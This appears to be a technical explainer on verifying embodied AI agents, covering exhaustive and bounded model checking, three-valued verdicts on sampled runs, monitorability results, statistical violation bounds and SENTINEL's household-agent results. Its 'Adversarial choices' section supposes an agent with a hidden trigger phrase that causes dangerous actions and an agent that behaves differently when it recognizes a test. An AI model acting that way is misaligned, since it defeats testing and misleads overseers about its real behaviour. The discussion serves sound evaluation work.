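The tool COOL-MC uses this to check neural-network policies. Starting in the initial state, it gets an action from the policy and adds only the states that this action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until none remain. The model checker Storm then computes the probability that the policy satisfies a rule in the resulting model. Storm calculates this probability over the whole model instead of estimating it from sampled runs, with only a small numerical error.

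One of COOL-MC's test environments is a frozen lake with 16 tiles, where an agent often slips sideways. Each move has three possible outcomes, so 20 moves allow up to 3.5 billion sequences even with a fixed policy. But the model has only 17 states, because only the agent's position affects what can happen next. COOL-MC can therefore safely merge sequences that reach the same state, which wouldn't be safe for most recorded household runs.

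*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) uses COOL-MC to check policies written by language models. The language model reads a formal description of the environment and writes all the numbers in a small neural network without training it. The largest network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the environments have between 17 and 16,496 states.

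It matters which states the policy reaches. In one environment, a taxi has to complete two jobs without running out of fuel. Two of the networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of the states, yet they completed both jobs with probability 1 because their poor choices were in states that didn't affect the outcome. A stricter rule forbids carrying a passenger with fewer than 4 units of fuel until both jobs are complete. One network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of the states but satisfied this rule with probability 0. After receiving the model checker's feedback, the language model fixed the network in one attempt.

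The guarantee applies only to the task the tool checked. Of six networks that completed two jobs with certainty, two had probability 0 of completing a third. They failed in states that follow the second job, and the original check did not need to explore those states.

The main drawback is that someone has to write a complete model of the environment, including the probability of every outcome. The policy must also be deterministic and memoryless, so its action can depend only on the current state. The household agents don't qualify, because their prompts include earlier actions. Treating this history as part of the state would make the policy memoryless, but then states would almost never repeat and the model would become an enormous tree again.

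Turning off a language model's random word choice doesn't necessarily make it deterministic either. Gross used this setting but still ran each experiment three times, because models on cloud services can give different answers to the same prompt. The finished policies don't have this problem, since the language model isn't used after it has written the network.

### Stopping after a few steps

Another option is to check every possible future, but only for a limited number of steps. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) does this for agents controlled by small neural networks.

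They first proved that some limit is necessary. If states contain real numbers, no algorithm can decide every "eventually" rule for such agents, even when the environment has no randomness. A real number can have infinitely many digits, so a state can store the entire memory of a computer program. An algorithm that could always tell whether the agent eventually reaches a certain state could therefore tell whether any program eventually stops, which Turing proved impossible.

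The team therefore used bounded CTL, in which every temporal operator has a step limit. For example, AX^k p means that p holds after exactly k steps on all paths. For bounded rules of the form "always safe for k steps", checking is decidable but coNP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

Their method turns the network, the environment and the rule into linear inequalities. A typical neuron computes y = max(0, x), which isn't linear, but it consists of two linear pieces. If x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, four inequalities and a variable d, which must be 0 or 1, describe the neuron exactly:

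- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u·d
- y ≤ x − l·(1 − d)

If d = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y to equal x. If d = 0, the first and third force y to be 0. The program adds similar inequalities for the environment and a condition that the rule is broken. A standard solver then looks for numbers that satisfy all of these constraints. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the rule holds.

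The team tested this on an aircraft collision-avoidance system with nine networks and 900 hidden neurons in total. An aircraft descends towards another between 129 and 133 feet below it. Every second the system issues an instruction, and the pilot may follow it with one of three accelerations. The rule requires a vertical distance of more than 100 feet after k seconds.

The researchers compared one large set of inequalities for all futures with a separate set for each of the 3^k futures. The table gives the times for the slowest descent, 19.5 feet per second, where the rule was true at every step:

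| Steps | Futures | Separate sets, eight processes | Separate sets, one at a time | One large set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.6 s | 0.7 s | 0.04 s |
| 2 | 9 | 2.9 s | 5.4 s | 4.4 s |
| 3 | 27 | 11 s | 26 s | 23 s |
| 4 | 81 | 40 s | 110 s | over 2 hours |
| 5 | 243 | 146 s | 434 s | over 2 hours |
| 6 | 729 | 797 s | 2,174 s | over 2 hours |

Each extra step multiplied the fastest method's running time by about four or five. If the time kept quadrupling, 20 steps would take almost 7,000 years. Running times depend heavily on the implementation, especially on how tightly it estimates the bounds l and u for each neuron, but the number of futures triples with every step regardless.

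Finding a violation can be much faster than proving that none exists, because the program can stop at the first one it finds. At 28.5 feet per second, the parallel method found a violation five steps ahead in less than four seconds.

Within the step limit, the guarantee is much stronger than sampling can provide, because it covers all of the infinitely many starting heights between 129 and 133 feet. But it covers only the three accelerations in the model, and a real pilot could choose one in between. The method also requires access to the network's weights, and 900 neurons is far fewer than a language model has.

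A robot can use a short limit if it repeats the check as it moves. *Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (Chandler, Porr and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of the wheeled robot that plans with a 15-state model. It has three tasks (drive straight, turn left and turn right) and plans up to three steps ahead. This is enough because a step can be an entire drive to the next obstacle, and every plan ends in a state where the robot should have time to plan again. However, passing a series of short checks doesn't prove that the robot will never drive into a dead end further on.

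### Checking the agent's own program

If an agent makes its decisions with explicit rules instead of a neural network, a tool can work out its possible states from the program. *Efficient Model Checking with Semantically-Equivalent Models for vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2025) does this for vGOAL, a programming language for autonomous robots. The tool starts with the initial state and repeatedly adds every state that the agents can reach next. It then passes the result to the model checker NuSMV, which evaluates the CTL rules.

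The tool computes each new state with the same code that runs the program. This avoids a common weakness of model checking, where an engineer makes a mistake when describing the program in another language. The rules include prohibitions and an "on some path" condition, which requires an error-free path to the end of the task.

The tests covered 30 scenarios with one to three delivery robots. Adding robots increased the number of states more than adding goals did, as one would expect, since three robots with 100 states each can have up to a million combinations. The number of states stopped growing once there were enough goals. Yang and Holvoet leave the explanation to future work.

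Building the model took most of the time. The team reduced this by storing the transitions for each state, so that the tool could reuse them when it reached the same state with a different goal. The work is now proportional to the number of states instead of the number of states times the number of goals.

Chandler and colleagues report a similar imbalance in an earlier project with a simulated car, where preparing the model took about three seconds and checking it took about 20 milliseconds.

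The guarantee for a vGOAL program covers every decision the program can make, as long as the model of its surroundings is correct. The guarantee doesn't extend to language models, because their decisions aren't available as rules. If a language model only suggested goals and a vGOAL program chose the actions, the tool could check the program for every goal the language model is allowed to suggest.

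### Splitting a task at its subgoals

The number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps, so several short tasks are much easier to check than one long one. If a tester splits a 20-step task into four parts of five steps, each part has 248,832 possible action sequences, and the four parts together have about a million.

This calculation assumes each part has only one starting state. A subgoal such as "the pan is on the stove" doesn't specify whether the cupboard is open or where the towel is. If each of the first three parts can end in ten relevant states, the tester has to check the next part from all ten. That makes 31 starting points and about 7.7 million sequences, which is still feasible.

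An invariant holds for the whole task if it holds in every part, from every state in which that part can start. Checking a rule like "if the stove is on, it must eventually go off" also requires passing information between the parts. If the stove is still on at the end of the second part, the check of the third part has to start with the requirement that the stove eventually go off.

*SENTINEL* samples several action sequences for each subgoal. With five sequences for each of four subgoals, a tester could simulate only 20 short segments and combine them into 5^4 = 625 complete paths. Like joining equal states into a graph, however, this works only if all the segments for one subgoal end in states that match in every respect that affects the next subgoal.

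The tester can also leave out objects. SENTINEL shortens its planning prompts by keeping only objects that its database lists as safety-critical or whose state the task changes. If the same filter reduced the model from 20 objects to 8, the number of states would fall from 2^80 to 2^32, or about 4 billion. That is much closer to the hundreds of millions of states that modern model checkers can handle, according to Yang and Holvoet. But the filter could also remove a dangerous object that the database doesn't list.

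### Handling many states or orders at once

Symbolic model checking represents sets of states with formulas instead of listing them. The formula "the oven is off" describes half of the 2^80 states in the example, and the checker can work out in one operation which states can follow from them. The result is as exact as if it had listed every state. But the formulas can become enormous when many properties depend on each other. The checker also needs the environment's behaviour as a formula, which brings back SENTINEL's second problem.

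Partial-order reduction avoids checking the same actions in different orders. If a robot has to close a window, wash a cup and fold a shirt, the result is the same in all six orders, so the checker may need only one. Ten such actions have about 3.6 million orders. The method works only if the actions don't affect each other and the rule doesn't depend on their order. It therefore doesn't suit moving paper away from a stove and switching the stove on, where the order matters. It also can't handle rules with "next", and its conditions are stricter for CTL than for LTL, so it usually saves less work for CTL.

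### Deciding where to branch

A tester who has to rely on sampling can still choose where to spend simulation time. Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng introduced sparse sampling in 1999 for planning in environments with too many states to list. From the current state, the planner tries each action several times in a simulator, then repeats this from each resulting state to a fixed depth.

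With A actions and C samples of each, the tree has about (A·C)^H branches at depth H. This doesn't depend on the number of states, so the tree is the same size whether a room has six states or 2^80. Kearns and his colleagues proved that the planner can use such a tree to choose a nearly optimal action, with a C that doesn't depend on the number of states either.

But the tree still grows exponentially with depth. If the planner samples five outcomes for each of 12 actions, three steps produce 216,000 branches and 20 steps produce about 4 × 10^35, far more than the number of action sequences.

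To test an existing agent, the tester needs to sample only the actions that the agent chooses. Five continuations at each of 20 steps would still give about 10^14 branches, but branching at only four points gives 625. The guarantee about nearly optimal actions doesn't apply to such a test, and a rare violation can be absent from all the samples.

The tester also has to decide how early to branch. Suppose there is time to simulate 100 steps. The tester could run five separate 20-step rollouts, or one 10-step beginning with nine different 10-step continuations. The second plan produces more endings, but they all share one beginning. If the robot moves the towel in that beginning, the tester won't see what happens when it doesn't.

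### Searching for violations on purpose

A program can also use the results of earlier runs to steer later ones towards a violation. In 2015, Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced adaptive stress testing to find near-collisions in simulations of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Their program controls the random events in the simulator and gets a higher score when a run comes closer to a failure and when the events are more probable. Scoring probability keeps it from finding only failures that require an unlikely series of coincidences.

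For the candle rule, the score could be the smallest distance between the flame and the towel. The program would save the states from which the candle came closest, restart the agent there, and keep the continuations with the lowest scores. This can find violations that rarely appear in ordinary rollouts. It works less well when nothing indicates that a violation is near. For example, a robot may give no sign that it will put a metal spoon in the microwave until it picks up the spoon.

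A violation found this way is as real as any other in the simulator, provided the search chose only among things the agent and the simulator could have done anyway. But, as with the transit planner's percentages, the share of runs with a violation depends on the search, so it no longer measures how often the agent breaks the rule.

The tester can correct for this if the probabilities are known. Suppose the search makes the agent take a risky action in half of the runs, but the agent would normally take it in one run out of 500. Each run with the risky action should then count 1/250 as much as an ordinary one. For a language model, the tester needs the probability of every output that the search selected, and some providers don't make these probabilities available.

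The choice of scenes can have the same effect. *SENTINEL* deliberately places hazards along the agent's path or at its destination. This is a sensible way to find problems, but the resulting violation rates are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary home.

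## What does a verdict on sampled trajectories prove?

Every path in a merged tree is also a path in the full tree, but the full tree has branches that no rollout took. These unseen branches give an "on all paths" rule more chances to fail and an "on some path" claim more chances to succeed. A verdict on the merged tree is therefore conclusive only if extra branches can't change it:

| Formula | Verdict on the merged tree | What it proves about the full tree |
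|---|---|---|
| AG p (p always holds) | False | AG p is false, because a rollout reached a state without p |
| AG p | True | Nothing; an unseen branch may break the rule |
| EF p (p is possible) | True | EF p is true, because a rollout reached p |
| EF p | False | Nothing; an unseen branch may reach p |
| AF p (p is bound to happen) | False | AF p is false, but only if a run truly ended without reaching p |
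| AF p | True | Nothing; an unseen branch may never reach p |
| AG EF p (p always remains possible) | True | Nothing; an unseen branch may lead to a state with no way back |
| AG EF p | False | Nothing; an unseen branch may lead back to p |

The start state is an exception because every path contains it. If p holds there, for example, AF p is true whatever the unseen branches contain. A conclusive verdict applies only to the tested agent in the simulator, and only if the recording and labels are correct.

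A run has truly ended if nothing would change after its last recorded state. The vision-language agents in *SENTINEL* can end a run themselves with a "stop" action. If the stove is on at that point and nobody else in the simulator can turn it off, it stays on, and the run breaks the rule that the stove must eventually go off. A run that reached the step limit with the stove still on doesn't prove that the rule was broken.

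Recoverability, AG EF safe, is the hardest case. Suppose a robot knocks over a vase, and ten recorded continuations all leave it broken. These don't rule out an eleventh continuation that repairs it. The tester may know that the simulator has no action for repairing a vase, or that the run ended with the vase in pieces. Either fact about the simulator would refute the rule, but no number of sampled continuations can establish it.

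### "Unknown" as a third verdict

*SENTINEL*'s pseudocode returns "SAFE" if no rule fails on the merged tree. According to the table, "unknown" would be more accurate. In 1999, Glenn Bruns and Patrice Godefroid developed a version of model checking for incomplete models that can return "unknown". Propositions and formulas can each be true, false or unknown in a given state. If the checker returns true or false, that verdict remains correct when someone fills in the missing information.

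A tester can apply three-valued logic to a merged tree by giving every node one extra child that represents the unseen branches. All propositions are unknown in this child, and it loops back to itself. The checker ranks the values, from lowest to highest, as false, unknown and true. "And" and "on all paths" take the lowest value of their inputs, while "or" and "on some path" take the highest.

In the kitchen tree, AG ¬(on ∧ near) is false because the stove is on beside the paper at one node. If the tester removes the rollout containing that node, the verdict becomes unknown rather than true. EF on is true with or without that rollout.

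An ordinary checker can compute these verdicts in two passes. The tester first rewrites the formula so that "not" applies only to atomic propositions, and treats "on" and "not on" as two separate propositions. The pessimistic pass counts every unknown proposition as false, and if the formula comes out true, the verdict is true. The optimistic pass counts every unknown proposition as true, and if the formula comes out false, the verdict is false. Otherwise, the verdict is unknown.

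This also proves that sampling can't settle recoverability. In the pessimistic pass, no safe state is reachable from the extra children, so AG EF safe is false. In the optimistic pass, every node has an extra child that counts as safe, so AG EF safe is true. The verdict is therefore unknown for every merged tree, however many rollouts it contains. It can change only if the tester removes some of the extra children, for example at the end of a run that truly ended.

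*Probabilistic Model Checking of Incomplete Models* (Arora and Rao, 2017) uses the two passes for systems with known probabilities, to check simulation programs in which some modules are unfinished or may be wrong. Suppose a rule requires at least 90% of runs to be safe. If 85% are safe, 5% are unsafe and 10% are unknown, the verdict is unknown, because the true share of safe runs could be anywhere from 85% to 95%. Arora and Rao run the model checker, PRISM, twice and didn't have to change it.

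In their models, all the branches and their probabilities are given, and only the labels can be unknown. Unknown labels would also be useful for household agents. If the simulator has no label for "hot", for example, the verdict on the rule against drinking hot liquids would be "unknown" instead of an automatic pass.

The two passes sometimes return "unknown" when a definite verdict is possible. For example, if the label "on" is unknown, they return "unknown" for "the stove is on or not on", although that statement is always true.

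### Evidence from several runs together

One rollout can show that an invariant fails, but for some branching rules it takes two or more rollouts together to show a failure. What sampled trajectories can prove is a question for runtime verification, in which a program called a monitor observes a system while it runs. Like a tree merged from rollouts, a monitor's record is finite, so some rules can't be settled from it. *Adventures in Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the rule that every request must eventually get an answer, which no finite observation can confirm or refute.

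*If At First You Don't Succeed*, by Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb, studies monitors that collect traces from several runs of the same system, each starting from the beginning. The logic it uses can express everything CTL can, but its basic statements, such as "the system can't do a" and "after every a, φ holds", are about actions instead of states.

A robot breaks the rule "the robot can't start by moving the paper, or it can't start by switching on the stove" if it can start either way, which makes it inconsistent. A single run can't prove this, because it has only one first action. In the kitchen example, R1 starts by moving the paper and R3 starts by switching on the stove, so together they prove the violation.

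The verdict is less clear if the two runs split later. Suppose the rule is "after picking up the knife, the robot can't cut, or it can't walk away." In one run the robot picks up the knife and cuts, and in another it picks up the knife and walks away. These runs prove a violation only if the robot was in the same state after picking up the knife each time. It may not have been, which is the hidden-state problem of merged trees again.

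Achilleos and colleagues solve this problem by assuming that some actions are deterministic, meaning that repeating the action from the same state always leads to an equivalent state. A rule may contain "or" between two statements about the future only if all the actions before the "or" are deterministic. It may also contain "and", "after every a" and endless repetition, but not "can".

For rules of this kind, they prove that a correct monitor always exists. It never rejects a system that obeys the rule, and for every system that breaks the rule, some finite set of traces is enough for the monitor to reject it. The second guarantee also assumes that all internal steps visible to the monitor are deterministic. They also prove that any rule that can be monitored in this way is equivalent to one of these.

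The proof that "can" is impossible to monitor assumes that a monitor rejects a system that can't do a, based on some set of traces. Adding a branch that starts with a produces a system that can do a but can still generate all the old traces, so the monitor would wrongly reject it too. This is why a false verdict on EF p proves nothing. The same is true of a false verdict on recoverability, because adding a way back from every state that lacks one wouldn't remove any recorded trace.

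What a set of traces proves depends on what the monitor can observe. In one of their examples, a server made of several message-passing programs breaks a rule, and two traces prove it. If the programs hide their internal messages, the traces no longer prove it, because the monitor can't determine whether they passed through equivalent states. A tester who stores only labels and discards the prompts has the same problem.

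### How many traces does a violation need?

Achilleos and colleagues also calculate a minimum number of traces from the form of the rule. They assign it a number lb as follows:

- lb(false) = 0, where "the system can't do a" counts as "after every a, false"
- lb(true) = ∞, because nothing can break it
- lb(after every a, φ) = lb(φ)
- lb(φ and ψ) = the smaller of lb(φ) and lb(ψ)
- lb(φ or ψ) = lb(φ) + lb(ψ) + 1

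Endless repetition doesn't change lb, and proving a violation takes at least lb + 1 traces. The knife rule has one "or" between two statements with lb = 0, so its lb is 1 and a violation takes at least two traces to prove. If the tester adds "and the robot can't start by dropping a plate", lb falls to 0, because a single run that starts with a dropped plate breaks the combined rule. The result applies only if the alternatives in each "or" start with different actions, because otherwise one trace might break several of them at once.

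The minimum is two traces, but there is no maximum. One of their rules for a server is that if it can allocate memory, it can't close the connection, and the same applies after every answered query. They describe one faulty server that takes three traces and another that takes four. The more queries the server answers before the fault appears, the more traces it takes.

The monitor may also need more runs than traces. It only observes the system and can't steer it towards the missing trace, which may take a long time to appear. In another example, two traces would be enough, but the monitor needs at least three runs because it stops recording once it has stored a new trace.

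One bad run is always enough to prove that an agent violates a household rule printed in *SENTINEL*, because none of those rules combines two statements about different futures with "or". The theorems matter when a tester wants to know whether an agent is consistent.

The results also don't cover every way of combining runs. Achilleos and colleagues mention an earlier method by da Silva and de Melo, who merged program traces into a model and checked it. The merged model can violate rules that the real program satisfies, just as a graph of joined states can contain paths that no rollout took. Da Silva and de Melo therefore recommend the method only for finding possible problems alongside ordinary testing.

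### From "never" to "how often"

Nearly every prohibition is broken somewhere in the full tree of a language-model agent's possible runs, so asking how often the agent breaks a rule is more useful than asking whether it ever could. Statistical model checking estimates how often by sampling many random runs of the system and counting those that break a temporal rule.

Suppose each run breaks the rule with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that none of k runs breaks it is (1 − p)^k. This chance falls below 5% when p is greater than 1 − 0.05^(1/k), so a tester who sees no violations in k runs uses that value as an upper bound on p.

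| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the violation rate | Chance that an agent failing 1 run in 10 passes them all | Chance that an agent failing 1 run in 100 passes them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 59% | 95% |
| 20 | 14% | 12% | 82% |
| 59 | 5% | 0.2% | 55% |
| 100 | 3% | under 0.01% | 37% |
| 299 | 1% | under 0.01% | 5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The usual five trials in *SENTINEL* can only rule out violation rates above 45% for a given task. For larger numbers of runs k, the bound is approximately 3/k.

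Even a violation rate of 0.1% per task isn't necessarily safe. A robot that does ten tasks a day does 3,650 a year, so it would have a 97% chance of breaking the rule at least once in that year. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm a violation causes, which could range from a spilled glass of water to a house fire.

If some runs do break the rule, the tester can estimate the rate in both directions. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that the measured share of violations in n independent runs differs from the true rate by e or more with a probability of at most 2·exp(−2ne²). If the tester allows a probability d of being wrong, setting the two equal and solving for n gives:

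n = ln(2/d) / (2e²)

For 95% confidence (d = 0.05) and a margin of 5 percentage points (e = 0.05), the tester needs 738 runs. A margin of 1 point requires 18,445 runs. With five runs, the margin is 61 points, which is too wide to be useful.

The number of runs required by the formula doesn't depend on the number of possible states or steps, so statistical model checking avoids the state-space explosion. But the formula requires more runs than necessary when violations are rare. Estimating the violation rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 1.8 million runs, whereas 2,995 runs without a violation are enough for an upper bound of 0.1%.

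A single violation proves that the true violation rate isn't zero, but little more. If one of five sampled runs breaks the rule, the exact 95% confidence interval for that rate is 0.5% to 72%.

### Estimating recovery

Each run passes or fails these formulas on its own. That works for rules about single runs, but recoverability depends on what else could have happened from each state in the run.

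If a run ends safely, every earlier state in it had a way back to safety. So if 59 runs all end safely, the tester can be 95% confident that at most 5% of runs reach an unrecoverable state before the recording ends. But a state satisfies the literal rule even if recovery from it is very unlikely, so a tester will usually want to know how likely recovery is.

A recorded run contains only one continuation from each state, which can't show whether the robot recovers nearly always or half the time. The tester has to restore each visited state and run new continuations from it. If the robot recovers in all 29 continuations from a state, its recovery rate there is above 90% with 95% confidence. Five recorded runs of 20 steps visit about 100 states, so testing every state this way takes 2,900 continuations. To be 95% confident about all 100 states at once, the tester needs 73 continuations per state,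 or 7,300 in total. The result covers only the states visited in these five runs.

### Are the runs independent?

*SENTINEL* explains why it doesn't calculate such bounds. Statistical model checking assumes independent runs of one fixed random process. The paper argues that agents based on foundation models don't meet this assumption, because their behaviour varies with the prompt, the temperature (which controls how random the model's word choice is) and the model version the provider offers.

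This calls for care, but the bounds can still be used. The tester can keep all three of these fixed, along with the task and the starting state. Each rollout then starts with the same prompt, the model makes new random choices, and nothing carries over from the previous run. Such runs are independent and come from the same process. The formulas use only the results, so the tester doesn't need to know the probabilities.

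The prompt can vary between runs. If users phrase an instruction in ten ways, the tester can pick one at random for each run, and the bound then applies to that mixture of phrasings. Using one phrasing for all the runs would test only that phrasing.

In SENTINEL's pseudocode, all rollouts share one list of subgoals, which causes a different problem with independence. Suppose one list in ten always leads to a violation and the others never do. If every rollout had its own list, five rollouts would all be clean 59% of the time. With a shared list, they would all be clean 90% of the time. In this extreme case, five clean rollouts are no more evidence than one, and the upper bound on the violation probability is 95% instead of 45%. The tester can fix this by asking for new subgoals before each rollout, which takes a few more calls to the model.

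Other mistakes have the same effect. A simulator that uses the same random seed every time may repeat the same accident or lucky escape. An agent with a memory may learn from earlier runs. The agent's software may also store the model's answer to a prompt and reuse it, which makes the five runs copies.

The provider may also change the model without changing its name. A tester can partly guard against this by repeating some runs on a later day and comparing the results. An open-weight model on the tester's own computer avoids this problem because the file stays the same.

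The bound applies only to the version of the agent that was sampled. If the provider releases a new version or the developer edits the prompt, the agent becomes a different random process, and 2,995 clean runs of the old one guarantee nothing about it. The update may also have fixed violations found earlier, but the old counterexamples are still useful as situations to test first.

### Chosen tasks

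A bound applies to the tasks from which the runs came. *SENTINEL* runs five trials in each of 211 scenes, which gives 1,055 trajectories per agent. If these are independent, Hoeffding's formula gives a margin of about 4 percentage points for the agent's average safety score. If the five trials for a scene share a list of subgoals, the tester can count on only 211 independent results, and the margin is about 9 points. The average is therefore much more reliable than the verdict on any one task.

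Even with a margin of error, an average over scenes with planted hazards does not estimate the rate in an ordinary home. To estimate that rate, someone would have to record how often people ask for each task and draw the test tasks in the same proportions.

### Many rules and repeated attempts

Checking many rules at once makes it more likely that some bounds are wrong. If a tester calculates a separate 95% bound for each of 100 rules, on average up to five will be too low. Dividing the 5% among the rules solves this, but with five clean runs it raises the bound for each rule from 45% to 78%.

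It is often better to count a run as a failure if it breaks any of the rules. If 2,995 runs break none of the 100 rules, the chance that a run breaks at least one of them is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This bound also holds for each rule individually, without a correction for multiple testing.

If the labels are sometimes wrong, checking more rules also produces more false alarms. Suppose a labelling error wrongly makes a rule fail in one check out of 1,000. Five runs with 100 rules are 500 checks, so there is a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. The tester should look at the full recording before treating a violation as conclusive.

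Repeating a failed test can make almost any agent pass. An agent that fails one run in ten has a 59% chance of passing a batch of five, but if the developer can run three batches and report the best one, the chance is 93%. An agent that fails half of its runs needs 62 runs on average to produce five clean ones in a row. The tester therefore has to count every run, and either fix the number of runs in advance or use a sequential test designed for stopping early.

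Choosing between versions has the same effect. If a developer tries 20 prompts that each fail one run in ten, about twelve will pass five runs without a violation, even though they are no better than the rest. The developer can use these runs to choose a prompt, but has to calculate the bound from new runs with that prompt.

*SENTINEL* can return its counterexamples to the agent and let it revise its plan up to three times. If the agent gets this help only during testing, the improved result doesn't apply to the agent people will use. If the feedback loop is part of the final product, the tester should treat the whole loop as one run and count only the violations that remain at the end.

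### Adversarial choices

All of these bounds assume random sampling. Suppose an agent does something dangerous whenever an instruction contains a certain odd phrase, and one ordinary instruction in a million contains it. A test with 2,995 random instructions has a 0.3% chance of including the phrase. The 0.1% bound is correct for ordinary users, but someone who knows the phrase can cause the violation every time.

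The same applies if a person deliberately puts objects where the robot will knock them over, which replaces the random starting states with the worst ones. It also applies if the agent behaves differently when it recognizes a test. The test runs and the real ones then come from different processes, so even a million clean test runs would be weak evidence of how the agent behaves outside the test.

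To rule out an adversarial choice, the tester needs to check every option, for example by exhaustively model checking a small model. Where that isn't possible, the tester can use a guided search to look for the worst options. If the search finds no violation, no formula like 1 − 0.05^(1/k) can turn that result into a bound, because the runs weren't sampled at random and an adversary may be better at searching.

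## What have these checks found in embodied agents?

Agents that finish a household task in simulation often break a safety rule on the way. In *SENTINEL*'s trajectory tests, an agent running on GPT-5.5 completed the task in 67.8% of runs, broke no safety rules in 67.3%, and did both in 51.7%. With Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 60.2%, 55.0% and 41.2%. The GPT-5.5 agent therefore broke at least one rule in about a quarter of its successful runs, and the Opus 4.7 agent in nearly a third. These rates may differ for newer models.

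The tests cover 211 scenes in AI2-THOR, with five runs in each. The team created the hazards from templates that specify the hazard type, the objects required and the actions involved. Of the 211 tasks, 120 are short, and some of these need only one action, such as switching on a microwave that is already in view. The other 91 are long. The team picked these from ALFRED, an existing collection of household tasks for AI2-THOR, choosing ones with potential hazards, such as placing a candle in a room with flammable objects.

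### Short and long tasks

The breakdown by task length covers somewhat older models. The text agents write out all their actions in advance, while the vision agents get a new camera image before each action. All figures are percentages of runs.

| Agent | Safe, short tasks | Safe, long tasks | Safe and successful, short tasks | Safe and successful, long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, text | 86.4 | 10.3 | 51.4 | 3.7 |
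| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 43.1 | 5.7 | 18.3 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, text | 49.4 | 6.2 | 24.7 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, text | 49.7 | 15.4 | 23.9 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5, vision | 87.8 | 41.4 | 51.9 | 30.8 |
| GLM-4.6V, vision | 72.8 | 35.9 | 35.0 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, vision | 64.8 | 42.5 | 31.5 | 25.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B, vision | 69.7 | 87.6 | 26.3 | 1.8 |

On long tasks, every text agent was both safe and successful in fewer than 4% of runs. GPT-5 with camera images reached 30.8%, but on short tasks it did no better than the text version. *SENTINEL* suggests that seeing the room helps an agent notice hazards. That may be right, but the vision agent also chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one, while the text agent works from a fixed list. Testing a text agent that gets an updated list of objects after every step would show which difference matters more.

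An agent can have a high safety rate because it never takes the risky steps in a task, such as picking up a candle that could set fire to towels. Gemma-3-27B was safe in 87.6% of its long runs, the best result in that column, but completed the task in only 4.8% of them. The joint rate is therefore more informative than the safety rate.

The figures for the text version of GPT-5 on short tasks are inconsistent. It completed 70.0% of these runs, and 13.6% of the runs were unsafe. At least 56.4% must therefore have been both successful and safe, but the paper gives 51.4%. Either one of the figures is wrong or they cover different sets of runs. The drop on long tasks is much too large for this discrepancy to explain.

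### From plans to trajectories

SENTINEL tested four of the models at all three of its levels. The table gives the share of safety requirements that each model translated into a correct LTL formula, then the shares of its plans and of its trajectories that were both safe and successful. The prompts for the plans and trajectories included the safety rules in LTL.

| Model | Correct translations | Safe and successful plans | Safe and successful trajectories |
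|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.5% | 88.8% | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 84.6% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 76.3% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5 | 51.4% | 67.7% | 30.8% |

The four models rank in the same order for translations and plans. *SENTINEL* concludes that a model has to interpret the rules correctly before it can plan safely. But GPT-5, which came last on both, produced about twice as many safe and successful trajectories as any other model. At least among these four, better translations and plans did not predict better trajectories.

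Results fall sharply from plans to trajectories, but the two tests also differ in other ways. The plans are for VirtualHome, while the trajectories come from AI2-THOR and involve different tasks and deliberately added hazards. *SENTINEL* attributes many of the violations to the details of the actions and to controllers without safety checks. Measuring how much these factors contribute would require checking plans and trajectories for the same tasks in the same simulator.

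Individual recordings show that a reasonable plan can go wrong in execution. In one, the robot picks up a wine bottle and then opens an overhead cabinet, which causes a collision because it is still holding the bottle. Reversing the order might not help, since the open cabinet could block the robot's way to the bottle. The plan does not reveal this problem, which depends on where the objects are and how the arm moves.

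Including the rules in the prompt improved planning for all four models. For trajectories, it raised GPT-5's joint rate from 22.9% to 30.8%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 19.6% to 11.1%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 20.1% to 15.2%, and DeepSeek V3.1's from 21.0% to 15.0%. Those three models' runs were slightly safer with the rules, but they completed fewer tasks.

### How many tasks were safe in all five runs?

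All of these rates are per trajectory. A merged tree fails if even one of its five rollouts is bad, so the share of tasks with a clean tree can be much lower than the share of clean trajectories.

Suppose the five runs of a task are independent and each is safe with probability p. All five are then safe with probability p^5. GPT-5.5's safety rate of 67.3% is an average of p over all the tasks, which leaves a wide range of possibilities:

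- If p is 0.673 for every task, the expected share of clean trees is 0.673^5, or about 14%.
- If the agent is always safe on 67.3% of the tasks and never safe on the others, the share is 67.3%.

Every other combination falls between these two. The average of p^5 can't be lower than the fifth power of the average of p, and it can't be higher than the average of p, because p^5 is never greater than p. For Claude Opus 4.7, the same calculation gives a range from 5% to 55%.

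Separate safety rates for short and long tasks narrow the possible range for the share of clean trees. The text version of GPT-5 was safe in 53.6% of all its runs, and from that figure alone, anywhere from 4% to 54% of its trees could be clean. But it was safe in 86.4% of runs on short tasks and 10.3% on long ones. At least 0.864^5, or 48%, of its short-task trees must therefore be clean, which is about 58 of the 120. Even if none of its long-task trees were clean, that would be 27% of all 211 tasks.

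The trajectory rate shows the share of runs that went wrong. The tree rate shows the share of tasks on which the agent went wrong at least once in five attempts. The team could easily calculate the tree rate from the same recordings.

### Do counterexamples make an agent safer?

The team also tested whether an agent can learn from its violations. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 got the checker's counterexamples and could revise its behaviour up to three times. For comparison, the same kind of agent got feedback from a language-model judge, which was also Opus 4.7. The table gives the improvements in percentage points:

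| Source of feedback | Successful | Safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENTINEL's checker | +11.3 | +10.8 | +14.6 |
| Language-model judge | +12.3 | +5.2 | +8.5 |

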